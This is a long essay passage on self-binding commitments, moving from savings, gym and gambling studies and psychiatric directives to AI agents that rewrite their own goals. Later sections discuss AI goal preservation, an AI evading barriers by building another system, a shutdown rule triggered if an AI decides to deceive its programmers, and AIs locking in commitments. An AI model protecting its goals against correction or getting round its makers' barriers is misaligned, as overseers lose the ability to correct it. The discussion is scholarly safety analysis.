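If weak restrictions fail, stricter ones might not work either, because people may avoid them. *Loose knots* (2025), by the economists Dean Karlan and Leigh Linden, compared two savings accounts for schoolchildren in Uganda. One paid out in vouchers for school expenses and the other in cash, which the children could spend on anything. *Karlan and Linden (2014) on Savings for Education in Uganda* (2015), a summary of an earlier version, gives the number of schools as 136.

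The children saved more in the cash account. Where the programme also reached out to parents, the cash account led to more spending on school supplies and raised test scores by a modest 0.10 standard deviations. The voucher account had no such effect. The restriction that guaranteed the money would go on education therefore did less for education than the one that left the choice open. But test scores rose only where the programme also worked with parents, who may have supplied some of the discipline that the account did not.

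In an American experiment reported in *Self Control and Commitment*, John Beshears and colleagues asked adults to divide a sum of money between an account they could draw on freely and one that limited early withdrawals. When both accounts paid the same interest, people put the most money in the restricted account if it allowed no early withdrawals. When the restricted account paid more interest, its strictness made no clear difference, presumably because some people then chose it just for the interest.

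These results are compatible because the two experiments restricted different things. Beshears and colleagues varied when people could have their money, and the Ugandan programme varied what children could buy with theirs. Someone who fears spending too early has a reason to lock the money away until a set date, but not to decide now what they will need by then.

The results for behaviour are also mixed. In one gym experiment, contracts with money at stake raised visits by 21%, and contracts without money at stake raised them by 8%. In a study in Malawi published in 2025, however, Laura Derksen and colleagues offered men either an appointment for an HIV test or a financial commitment, in which they would lose money if they did not get tested. Appointments more than doubled the rate of testing, while most of the men who chose to risk money lost it. An appointment is among the mildest restrictions,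 and missing one costs no money. When a failure does little harm, it makes sense to try something like an appointment first and reserve penalties for people it does not help.

### Do people want what they sign?

Economists often treat acceptance of a restriction as evidence that people know they need it. Mariana Carrera and colleagues tested this assumption in a gym experiment with 1,248 people, published in 2022. They offered contracts that paid people only if they went to the gym often enough, as an alternative to the same payment with no conditions. Many accepted, and the contracts increased attendance. But the researchers also offered contracts that paid only if people went *less* than a certain amount. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

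Some people may exercise too much, but hardly anyone can need protection from exercising both too much and too little. Many of those who signed had probably misjudged what the contract was worth or accepted it because it was offered. Acceptance also had little to do with how time-inconsistent people were. Giving people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. This fits John's finding that people who understand their weakness are more wary of contracts. These results also cast doubt on take-up rates in other experiments, which rarely offer an opposite contract as a check.

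Another check is whether people still choose a restriction that isn't free. In one laboratory experiment in John's table, people doing a tedious task could block their own access to a tempting story. When blocking was free, 38% chose it, and when they had to give something up for it, 26% still did. So some people want restrictions enough to make a sacrifice for them, as the temptation model predicts, but the share who accept a free offer overstates how many.

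Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, asked why people so seldom buy restrictions on their own choices if so many prefer immediate rewards and later regret it. He meant restrictions with no other attraction, which excludes pension plans with tax advantages. Experimenters offer restrictions directly to people, but few businesses sell them.

Laibson answered with a model of procrastination in which demand for restrictions depends on how much the value of a person's time varies from day to day, how much they lose by delay, how far they underestimate their own procrastination, and how much the restriction costs. An invented example shows how the first three work. Suppose someone loses 1 for every day they leave a form unfinished, and loses 2 by filling it in on a quiet day or 20 on a busy one. Half of all days are quiet. If they bound themselves today to do it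 tomorrow, before knowing which kind of day tomorrow will be, they would lose 11 on average. If they waited for the next quiet day, they would lose only 3 on average, including the delay.

A procrastinator will waste some quiet days, but they would have to waste four out of five before waiting became as bad as binding themselves. Even then, they would see no reason to bind themselves if they wrongly believed they would use the next quiet day. Laibson did his own calculations with more realistic figures and concluded that the downsides of binding often outweigh its perceived benefits and that demand for it is the exception.

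His answer helps explain why restrictions are rare, but it does not show that people are right to do without them. Some people would gain nothing from a restriction, and others would gain a lot but do not know it. Cofone's voucher experiment, in which slightly more people paid to keep their options open than to close them, does not distinguish between these groups either.

Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, suggested that naive people may end up restricted without seeking it. They may join an organisation because its members have done well, without understanding that its rules are the reason. For instance, someone might choose a strict employer because its staff seem to retire comfortably. This could protect some people who would never sign a contract for their own good, but only if the organisation's past members had similar weaknesses.

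### Regret, emergencies and rare disasters

The experiments are much better at showing whether people kept to a plan than whether the plan was worth keeping. John judges people's welfare from the planning stage, when they give this month and next month equal weight. That convention is sensible for school fees, but it assumes that the earlier self is right. Researchers cannot tell from a bank balance whether a client gave up saving for a new roof out of impatience or because the roof no longer mattered to her.

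Ashraf and colleagues report some evidence that clients later approved of the restriction. By the end of the year, 110 of the accounts with a date had come due, and the owners of 109 chose to leave their savings there. By Mill's reasoning, this suggests they still wanted the restriction. But half of all the accounts held only 100 pesos, so many of these clients had little reason to withdraw. The six clients who reached a target balance are stronger evidence, because they locked their money up again even though some could have earned more interest elsewhere.

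These accounts also had an override: clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area, if they brought documents to prove it. Nobody did so in the first six months, but this is weak evidence that such exceptions are harmless or seldom needed. With only 202 clients, zero cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5% every six months, and few people would get a hospital certificate to recover two dollars.

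Rare disasters are much harder to study. John's 913 participants, followed for 130 days, provide about 119,000 days of observation. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a ruinous lapse each day, one would expect about 12 lapses in an experiment of that size. If the chance were 1 in a million, there would most likely be none, whether or not participants had bound themselves, even though that daily risk makes ruin almost certain over a long enough life.

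A larger experiment would not fully solve the problem, because the people in these studies could fail and try again. The woman from the bar could sign another contract, and a saver who loses 200 pesos knows to set a higher fine next time. The high default rates show that people often misjudge whether the restrictions they choose will work, and an agent that gets only one chance cannot correct that mistake.

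## Delays, guardians and expiry dates

Even an agent that gets only one chance can choose something between a permanent ban and an override it can use at any moment. Most of these intermediate arrangements come from law or from the 2008 debate about *Devil's Offers*.

| Arrangement | Who or what controls release | Errors it stops | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory delay | The agent, after a wait | Acts of a passing mood | Bad wishes that last |
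| Repeated confirmation | The agent, on several separate days | Acts of a rare mood | Bad wishes that last |
| Trial change | A timer | Changes with unexpected bad effects | Changes that the altered agent wants to keep |
| Majority of copies | The other copies | Mishaps to one copy | Weaknesses that all the copies share |
| Expiry date | The calendar | Bad restrictions that would never end | Ruin after a good restriction lapses |
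| Guardian | Someone else | Errors that nobody foresaw | The guardian's own errors and abuses |
| Own-strength rule | The agent's own skill | Ruin on impulse with borrowed powers | Ruin by agents who are able but unwise |

### What a delay achieves

Schelling thought the law's main protection against rash decisions was compulsory delay. Legislatures read a bill twice, and some offices issue marriage licences only in the daytime. These rules stop people from acting on a mood that passes before the wait is over.

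In the earlier race between permanent outcomes, about 8% of agents ruined themselves and 15% trapped themselves in a bad restriction. Suppose every permanent step takes effect only after a wait, during which the agent can cancel it. If 99% of the moods behind ruin and bad restrictions pass in that time, the daily chance of ruin falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, and that of a bad restriction from 0.0002 to 0.000002. The wish for a sound restriction persists, so its daily chance stays at 0.001. Ruin then comes first for about 0.1% of agents and a bad restriction for about 0.2%. In the earlier model, making every step harder by the same factor did not change the share of agents who reached each outcome. A delay helps because it blocks bad steps much more often than good ones.

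The wait has to be much longer than the average mood. If moods end at random, at a constant rate, a wait must last about 4.6 times as long as the average mood to outlast 99% of them. That is a little over a day for moods that average six hours, and four and a half months for moods that average 30 days.

Addiction doesn't pass during the waiting period, and someone whose values have slowly become corrupt may be calm. Suppose some dangerous wishes last indefinitely, while 99% of the rest still pass before the wait ends.

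| Share of dangerous wishes that last | Ruin | Bad restriction | Sound restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| A tenth | 1.1% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| Half | 4.4% | 8.8% | 86.8% |
| All | 7.7% | 15.4% | 76.9% |

If even a tenth of these wishes last, ruin is ten times as likely as it would be if none lasted, and a longer wait would hardly help. A delay relies on persistence as a sign of good judgement, which it often is, but an addict may be more persistent than anyone. A delay can also block good decisions. Schelling's patient could ask for help only in a brief surge of determination, and so would never get through a waiting period.

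A delay also makes an override useless in an emergency. A driver who has to wait a week to get his licence back can't drive his neighbour to hospital tonight. In the earlier example, removing the override was better than keeping it, because the expected loss from misuse was 20 and the expected gain from using it when needed was only 15. With a delay that prevents 99% of the misuse, keeping it is worth 14.8 if every need can wait, and 7.3 if half of them can't. Both are better than removal, but the urgent needs may be the ones that matter most.

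When the wait begins also matters. Some American states let people put themselves on a list of those who may not buy guns, mainly as protection against a suicidal crisis. Under Washington's 2018 law, people may revoke their registration once seven days have passed since they signed. Someone who signed last year can therefore apply to leave the list on the first day of a crisis, and is then protected only by the time officials take to process the form. In Virginia people can ask to leave at any time, but the police wait 21 days after the request before removing them, so the delay protects them in every later crisis too. Neither wait can stop anyone from using a gun that is already in the house.

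### Asking more than once

Schelling suggested that if people kept making shortsighted contracts, the law could require them to ratify each one three times, at set intervals. Unlike a delay, this requires the person to want the contract on several occasions, rather than merely fail to cancel it.

Suppose an agent wants to do something ruinous on one day in 100, and wants a sound restriction on 90 days in 100. If it has to confirm each request on two later, unrelated days, one ruinous request in 10,000 will get through, compared with 81% of the sound ones. The days have to be far enough apart, because confirming a request twice in the same bad week adds little protection.

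A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed a stricter version, in which a person would have to spend ten continuous hours on a choice without changing their mind, or even a tenth of their life, which is a century for someone a thousand years old. That would stop rash decisions, but also most sensible ones.

### Changes that undo themselves

Another commenter pointed to how Windows XP changed screen resolution. The computer went back to the old setting after a few seconds unless the user confirmed the new one, so a person who could no longer see anything didn't have to find the right button. An agent could edit its own mind in the same way, with a timer that reverses the edit unless the agent confirms it.

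As someone replied, the timer is there because the computer can't predict whether the new setting will work, not because users are weak-willed. A trial protects well against an edit that leaves the agent confused or helpless, but poorly against one that makes the agent want the edit, because an agent that has just made itself permanently blissful will gladly press "keep". The timer therefore has to reverse the change whatever the altered agent says, and the altered agent must have no access to the timer. The restored agent can then decide whether to make the change again. Yudkowsky worried that people would ignore a warning because they thought of an edit as a test they could always undo, and that this would destroy them.

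A third suggestion was to make many copies of oneself and let a majority, or two-thirds, rescue any copy that had made a mistake it couldn't reverse. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of backing a ruinous step, and their errors are independent, a majority will back it only 0.03% of the time. But copies of one mind are likely to make the same mistakes. If there is a 0.5% chance that all of them err together, adding more copies won't bring the risk below 0.5%.

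Miller liked the idea but noticed a practical difficulty. In Wright's world the copies would become free individuals, able to modify themselves, and their maker would have to support them until they were adults. The copies might also intervene wrongly, "rescuing" one of their number from a justified change of mind because it had learned something the others hadn't.

### Restrictions that run out

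An expiry date limits the damage from a bad restriction but also ends good ones. In the race model, an unprotected agent ruins itself before it adopts any restriction about 8% of the time. If every restriction runs out, the agent faces that risk again at each expiry, and after nine unprotected periods it is more likely than not to have ruined itself. It can avoid these gaps by renewing each restriction before it expires. This doesn't work for someone who signs a directive in case of dementia, because by the renewal date they may no longer understand what they are renewing.

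In 1996 Missouri opened a list on which gamblers could ban themselves from the state's casinos for life. The state's gaming commission later compromised by letting people apply to leave the list after five years, though anyone who doesn't apply stays banned. The usual argument for such a change is that a lifetime ban deters people who would accept a shorter one, which fits the finding that people often refuse strict restrictions.

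Even the lifetime ban was weaker than it sounded. Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *One Decade of Self Exclusion*, followed up 113 people four to ten years after they joined the list. Most had cut down on gambling, but half of those who tried to enter a Missouri casino after signing got in. Nelson and colleagues concluded that signing helped more than enforcement did. Some of the improvement may have happened anyway, since people tend to sign when their gambling is at its worst.

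### A guardian who judges the case

Miller preferred a guardian who can judge each case as it arises over rules fixed in advance. One commenter saw a further advantage in a guardian that many people use, because others will already have found its faults.

Psychiatry has a version of this arrangement called a self-binding directive, in which a patient consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment during a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient can't revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

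*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey of people on a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea and 10% did not. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82% were in favour, and most of these said that illness distorted their thinking. One supporter, whose views had been very different when last detained, wrote that doctors should act on the views the supporter held when well. Of the 65 opponents, about half had practical worries, and 40% said that their thinking when unwell was still valid.

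Only 5.6% of the people the charity wrote to completed a questionnaire, so the results may not represent patients in general. But many supporters knew from experience what they were asking for, since more than a third had been detained at least once, compared with a quarter of the opponents.

The Netherlands has had enforceable directives since 2008, but very few patients have made one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had, along with 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most of them valued the directives, as one would expect of people who had chosen to use them. One patient said that without a directive, doctors would have to wait until she was a danger to herself or others, which she never became. The policy expert said that just having a directive gave some patients enough peace of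 mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

The main complaint was that the restriction came too late. A crisis can develop within a couple of days, and court approval took much longer. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but authorisation still hadn't come after three days. In another case, the hospital ward didn't learn for a week that a patient had a directive asking for immediate medication. Making an agent wait before it can remove a restriction protects it from a passing mood, but making a guardian wait before imposing one leaves the agent free to act on that mood.

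It was also hard to tell when a directive should take effect. One patient's directive allowed "a bit of excitement", and she admitted it was difficult to say where normal excitement ended and illness began. Another patient's sister warned the clinic that the patient was getting worse. The staff had seen the patient the day before and thought she was fine, but within a few weeks it was clear the sister was right.

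A Dutch draft law would shorten the procedure so that a judge rules within three working days of the application. The *Memorie van toelichting*, the government's explanatory memorandum, says doctors could begin temporary compulsory treatment before the ruling. An independent psychiatrist would have to confirm that the circumstances described in the directive had arisen, and neither the hospital's medical director nor the prosecutor could depart from the directive's terms. The government opened a consultation on the draft on 21 March 2025, according to MIND (2025), an organisation that represents psychiatric patients. In May 2025 the government sent the draft to the Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) for advice, according to the court's *advies wetsvoorstel evaluatiewet wvggz en wzd*.

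Van Melle's team had proposed a ruling within 24 hours, but temporary treatment would make the longer wait less harmful. A more serious limitation is that the patient would also have to meet the ordinary criteria for compulsory treatment, including serious harm. The draft would therefore make treatment faster without clearly providing the earlier treatment that the patient who never became dangerous wanted from her directive.

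The draft handles changes of mind well. Patients could amend or withdraw a directive at any time, but only by repeating the steps they took to make it, including an independent assessment of their capacity to decide. A patient who is well therefore keeps the override and loses it only during the illness the directive was meant for.

Swiss law gives doctors more freedom. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, they may depart from an advance directive if they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. This rule is sensible for most medical directives, but it would defeat a self-binding one, which is meant to overrule what the patient says in a crisis.

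### Who restrains the guardian?

A guardian can be lazy, mistaken or corrupt. Schelling imagined one with the authority to have a person subdued, stop bartenders from serving them, and control their bank account and car keys. Few people need protection from so many things at once. A guardian who can only refuse particular requests has far fewer opportunities for abuse than one who can give orders.

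Two guardians can watch each other, so appointing a second to watch the first need not lead to a third, and so on. One psychologist told van Melle's team about a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one. The psychologist thought that the partner and the professionals should each check the other's influence on the patient's directive.

Requiring two guardians to agree before restraining an agent makes wrongful restraint less likely but wrongful release more likely. Suppose each guardian wrongly restrains the agent in 5% of the cases where it should be free, and wrongly releases it in 5% of the cases where it needs restraint. If their errors are independent, requiring agreement cuts wrongful restraint to 0.25% but raises wrongful release to almost 10%. If either can act alone, the two figures are reversed. A reasonable compromise is to let one guardian hold the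 agent briefly and require both to agree on anything longer. Under the Dutch draft, similarly, a clinician starts temporary treatment and a judge decides whether it may continue.

### Restrictions that other people demand

None of this helps someone who never wanted the restriction. Schelling feared that employers and courts would demand "voluntary" promises, as the Los Angeles judge did when he offered a woman probation if she agreed to be sterilized. Schelling compared this to lie-detector tests. By one estimate he quoted, between half a million and a million Americans would take one in 1982, many for employers. Anyone who refused seemed to have something to hide. He also imagined a marriage licence with an option to give up the right to divorce. Once the option existed, declining it would look like a lack of commitment, and nobody could be sure that those who accepted had done so freely.

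Delays and repeated confirmation don't protect an employee from an employer who wants a promise, because the employer will still want it next month. An expiry date gives the employee a way out only if they can afford to refuse when the employer asks them to renew. A secret way to cancel would protect them from the employer, but they could also use it whenever they were tempted.

It would be better to keep the restriction itself secret. A bargaining commitment has to be visible to work, but when people bind themselves against their own weakness, only those who enforce the restriction need to know about it. A gun dealer has to know that a sale is forbidden but doesn't need to know why. The register should also refuse to issue certificates of membership, since an employer could demand to see one. Voting booths protect voters from bribery and threats in a similar way, because voters can't prove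 how they voted. Secrecy would not have helped the woman in Los Angeles, because the judge could have checked whether she had gone through with the operation.

Schelling thought long-term restrictions were least dangerous when they didn't depend on the government to enforce them. That reduces the danger from the state, but an employer can coerce people without the state's help.

### Powers that people must build for themselves

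Yudkowsky's rule limits the help people get rather than what they may do, and the more dangerous an act is, the less help others may give. For some acts people would have to do their own engineering, and for the worst ones their own science, perhaps with that field's standard textbooks banned. He thought stopping people from using powers they had grown into was very different from handing them such powers too early, with selling the powers in a market somewhere in between. He wrote that nobody calls gravity a tyrant for not offering them a trip into space, and that anyone who works and studies hard enough can build a spaceship.

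The rule that people must learn neuroscience without textbooks before operating on themselves is partly a very long delay. A drunk man who has to study for ten years will be sober long before he can operate. Unlike an ordinary delay, the rule also tests competence. But one commenter objected that without textbooks, people can't learn safe methods or learn from other people's mistakes, so they have to make those mistakes themselves.

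Yudkowsky called this a fair point. He said he was used to artificial intelligence, where beginners accomplished nothing and had to get quite far before they could do harm. He wanted a lock that nobody could open without first learning how dangerous the thing behind it was. Brain surgery probably would not work like this. Yudkowsky himself wrote that some of the brain's pleasure centres would be relatively easy to stimulate, so people might learn how to ruin themselves long before they understood what they were doing.

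Someone also has to enforce the rule, and whoever decides which textbooks may exist has more power than any guardian in a werewolf contract. Hanson said the essay strengthened the impression that Yudkowsky wanted "a God to rule us all". The rule also does not help an agent that can already edit its own mind unaided, because that agent has passed the test.

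## Agents that can rewrite their own goals

An agent that can edit its own mind can avoid choosing an option by changing what it wants, without having to remove the option. A smoker might do the same if he could make himself stop liking cigarettes. The agent will then want to do what its plan requires, so nobody has to hold it to the plan. But it also has to decide which of its goals to leave unchanged.

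### Why an agent would protect its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argues that almost any sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence would protect its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. An agent judges its actions by its present goals, including the action of changing those goals. If it adopts different goals, it will pursue them for the rest of its existence, usually with bad results by its present standard. In his March 2008 conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), Omohundro gave the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books.

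He also described three exceptions. An agent's goal might be about its own utility function, for example to have the stored function read zero for as long as possible. An agent short of storage might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is that an agent might give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would hurt the agent too, and let others see that it has done so. Schelling's house buyer wouldn't have needed his bet if he could have made himself visibly unable to bear paying more than $16,000.

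Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added cases of hardship. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Most of these exceptions depend on other agents. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore concludes that an agent that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably keep its goals, since it would gain little from better treatment by others.

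*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the result needs three assumptions: the agent judges the future by its current utility function, it can predict how a change to itself will affect what it does, and the utility function does not itself favour such changes. An agent that cannot predict the effects of its own edits may lose its goals by accident.

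Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that giving up a goal is not irrational, even when the agent does it on purpose. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. By the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, and she stops painting. They conclude that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has.

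A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and can see that getting one depends on the button. This seems right, because she wants a blue wall, not just to avoid failing at whatever goals she happens to have. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that scored each moment by its goals at that moment would want to give itself very easy goals. One of the paper's authors agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and said that the argument does not predict what an agent will do. Omohundro's prediction therefore still stands for agents that care about outcomes as Marian does.

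### Making Tuesday agree with Monday

Omohundro's argument does not necessarily rule out rewriting one's preferences as a cure for time-inconsistency, because the agent choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday will stop ranking the options as it did on Monday if it does nothing. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that such an agent would regard its later selves as, in some sense, other agents, and might change its preferences to influence what they do.

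The agent now multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1+t+m) instead of 1/(1+t), where m is the number of days since it made the change. If it makes the change on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday.

| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |
| Judged on Tuesday, without the change | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 |
| Judged on Tuesday, with the change | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |

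Each passing day lowers t by one and raises m by one, so the weight on any particular date stays the same. On Tuesday the agent waits because it prefers to. It does as well as the resolute agent without resolve or a fee. If it is also offered 50 on Thursday, it will wait for that, which the consistent planner could not do.

The change also prevents a reversal of preferences while leaving the agent free to respond to news. Suppose it learns on Tuesday that Wednesday's payment has fallen to 20. It now values that payment at 6.7 and takes the 16, whereas an agent that on Monday had removed the option to take the 16 would have to wait for the 20. The change does not help a man who prefers to go home but enters the bar anyway, because his problem is failing to act on his preference.

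The change makes the agent more patient on later days than it was on Monday. A hundred days later, it will give up 16 that day for anything above about 16.16 the next day, whereas the unchanged agent would still demand more than 32. This is because on Monday the agent cared a great deal whether a reward came that day or the next, but hardly cared which of two distant days it came on, and the change makes it keep that preference when the distant days arrive.

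Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not change its utility function. Its makers may have prevented it from doing so, or it may have an easier way to bind its later self. It may also dislike changing itself. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine a person who most wants to marry someone extremely charitable, but dislikes the way such people put strangers before their families. The person could remove the dislike, but might feel that no longer minding a loved one's neglect would change them too much.

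Another reason is that the change takes time. An artificial intelligence racing to claim resources in an expanding universe would permanently lose some of them with every nanosecond of delay.

The last reason is that the agent needs a clock to measure m, and under relativity two clocks can measure different amounts of time. Suppose an agent makes the change and then sends a copy of itself on a very fast journey. When they meet again, ten days have passed for the agent and two for the copy. If both are offered 16 that day or 20 the next, the agent will wait and the copy will take the 16. Miller and Yampolskiy add that an agent partly bound by its past self's wishes might travel near the speed of light just to change how much time passes for it.

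### Refusing an act that seems right

This remedy requires an agent to know which of its preferences to correct. An agent whose reasoning is faulty may correct the wrong one. Yudkowsky's essay *Ethical Injunctions*, written two months before *Devil's Offers*, defends a cruder protection. He argues that one should refuse to do some things even when they seem right, because one is more likely to have made a mistake.

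Suppose that killing an innocent person who has helped you is right in one case in 10,000. An agent recognises every such case, but it also wrongly concludes that killing is right in 1% of the others. When it concludes that killing is right, it has only about a 1% chance of being correct. It should therefore refuse to kill every time unless a justified killing does over a hundred times as much good as an unjustified one does harm.

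Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect mistakes of this kind. The first is that human brains are "corrupted hardware", so people tend to find noble reasons for self-serving acts. The second is that some kinds of act, such as self-deception, occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways the person did not consider.

An agent aware of these dangers could include them in its calculation, but the same fault may affect that calculation too. In the example, a second check with the same error rate would raise the chance of being correct from 1% to 50% if its errors were independent of the first check's, but it would add nothing if the same fault affected both. Yudkowsky says that if an artificial intelligence had just decided to turn the Earth into paperclips, he would want it to shut down rather than assess whether this was reasonable in light of all the warnings it had received.

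He imagines giving an unfinished AI a rule that it must shut itself down if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right. While the AI is working properly, it will approve of the rule, because it understands that such a decision would probably mean something had gone wrong. A faulty later version would probably decide against shutting down, so the shutdown has to happen automatically. The rule resembles Ulysses' order to his crew, except that nobody else is there to enforce it.

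Omohundro doubted that barriers could hold a capable system trying to get past them. He thought that if its programmers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build another system to do it. Yudkowsky's rule avoids part of this problem because the system wants to keep the rule for as long as it is sound. But the rule also has to work after the fault appears, and Yudkowsky admitted he did not yet have the mathematics to ensure this.

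Yudkowsky was also unsure whether an injunction should ever be absolute. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, intending to sink it. A watchman discovered them but let them stay when they said they were escaping the Gestapo. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, considered warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky could not bring himself to condemn the decision, even though it endangered an innocent man who had helped them.

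### Committing before one has thought enough

An agent can adopt an injunction or a new set of preferences too early, before it knows what situations it will face. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a pressure to do this. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

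An agent that can rewrite its goals may fix them either to guard against its own later choices or to strengthen its position against an opponent. Kokotajlo points out that such an agent can commit itself just by altering its code. When several agents can do this, all of them would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each can gain by committing before the others do.

He imagines two artificial intelligences that each resolve to punish bullying severely, and only later discover that they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair bargain. Suppose the two have 100 units to divide, get nothing if they fail to agree, and one of them can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which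 gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, so the agent that can use only 50 gets 33 and the other gets 67. If each agent is committed to the solution that favours it, they demand 117 units between them and end up fighting.

Kokotajlo was not certain that this would be a serious problem. He considers the objection that people rarely make devastating threats today, and replies that people also find it hard to make such threats credible. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it. He once resolved to become "updateless", meaning that he would always follow the plan that looked best from his original outlook, whatever he learned later. He is now glad that he could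 not make this resolution binding.

In April 2025, a post titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two agents' demands from leading to disaster.

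In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin try to make early commitments less dangerous. In their version of Chicken, Alice faces a driver who can predict her perfectly. He may be a normal driver, who will swerve if he predicts that she will keep going whatever he does, or a crazy one, who never swerves.

| Alice's plan | Normal driver | Crazy driver | Average if 20% are crazy |
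|---|---|---|---|
| Never swerve | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Swerve if the other driver keeps going | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice commits to never swerving in a game of chicken because it hasn't occurred to her that some drivers are crazy. Then she sees the other driver keep going and realises that he may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she ignores this and sticks to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what she should have committed to at the start had she thought of crazy drivers then. She swerves if she should have estimated at that point that more than 10% of drivers are crazy.

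An open-minded commitment therefore allows an override for only some changes of mind. Schelling's smoker could escape his vow if someone invented a harmless tobacco that he had never thought of, but not because he now craved a cigarette. He would still be the one deciding whether his reason qualified.

Other people can also exploit the override. A normal driver who knows that Alice is open-minded can keep going on purpose, so that she thinks of crazy drivers and swerves. Macé and colleagues show that in general no rule can both protect an agent from this and let it follow the plan it now thinks it should have chosen. They prefer to accept the exploitation. This is sensible when 20% of drivers are crazy, because Alice then loses 1 on average if she is open-minded and 2 if she is closed-minded.

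They leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well. They note that an agent might choose to become closed-minded if it expected open-mindedness to give it preferences it does not now endorse. Parfit's young nobleman similarly feared that he would come to have preferences he did not endorse.

Commitments can also allow for renegotiation. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who act through computer programs that can read one another's code. Under mild assumptions about what the players believe, each prefers a program that can renegotiate. Each player also does at least as well as in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. This guarantee is modest, since in the division of 100 units it would secure 50 for the agent that can use them all and nothing for the other. In *Safe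 Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni warned that AIs, or the people involved in their decisions, might lock in commitments that rule out such improvements.

### Which day's preferences to keep

If the agent choosing between 16 and 30 waits until Tuesday to rewrite its preferences, it takes the 16, because m is 0 that day. Its preferences are then as consistent as if it had made the change on Monday, and it will never regret its choice. Perfect self-control ensures that the agent acts on the preferences it has when it makes the change, whether or not they are the right ones to keep.

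Perfect self-control therefore moves the problem to the moment when the agent fixes its goals. Someone who rewrote their values in a rage could stay vengeful forever, and by Omohundro's argument would protect those values as carefully as good ones. Orpheus is in this position if his values were mistaken when he fixed them.

Locking its goals permanently can still greatly improve an agent's prospects. Suppose an agent has only a 2.6% chance of avoiding ruin for a century. If it could end that danger by locking its goals, with a 5% chance of locking in bad ones, its chance of avoiding both ruin and bad goals would be 95%. It could also wait until it was calm and take advice first, unless a race to commit before other agents forced it to hurry.

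This calculation assumes that the agent edits itself only once, and accurately. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that when an agent optimises imperfectly, self-modification can make its alignment with its original goals deteriorate exponentially. Limited knowledge alone does not cause this. An agent that keeps the power to rewrite itself may therefore lose its goals through a series of small errors, even if it is never tempted. But if it gives up that power after the first edit, it cannot correct a mistake in that edit. Miller and Yampolskiy's change is less dangerous than fixing all of the agent's values, because it sets only how much weight the agent gives each date and leaves it free to learn what is worth having on that date.
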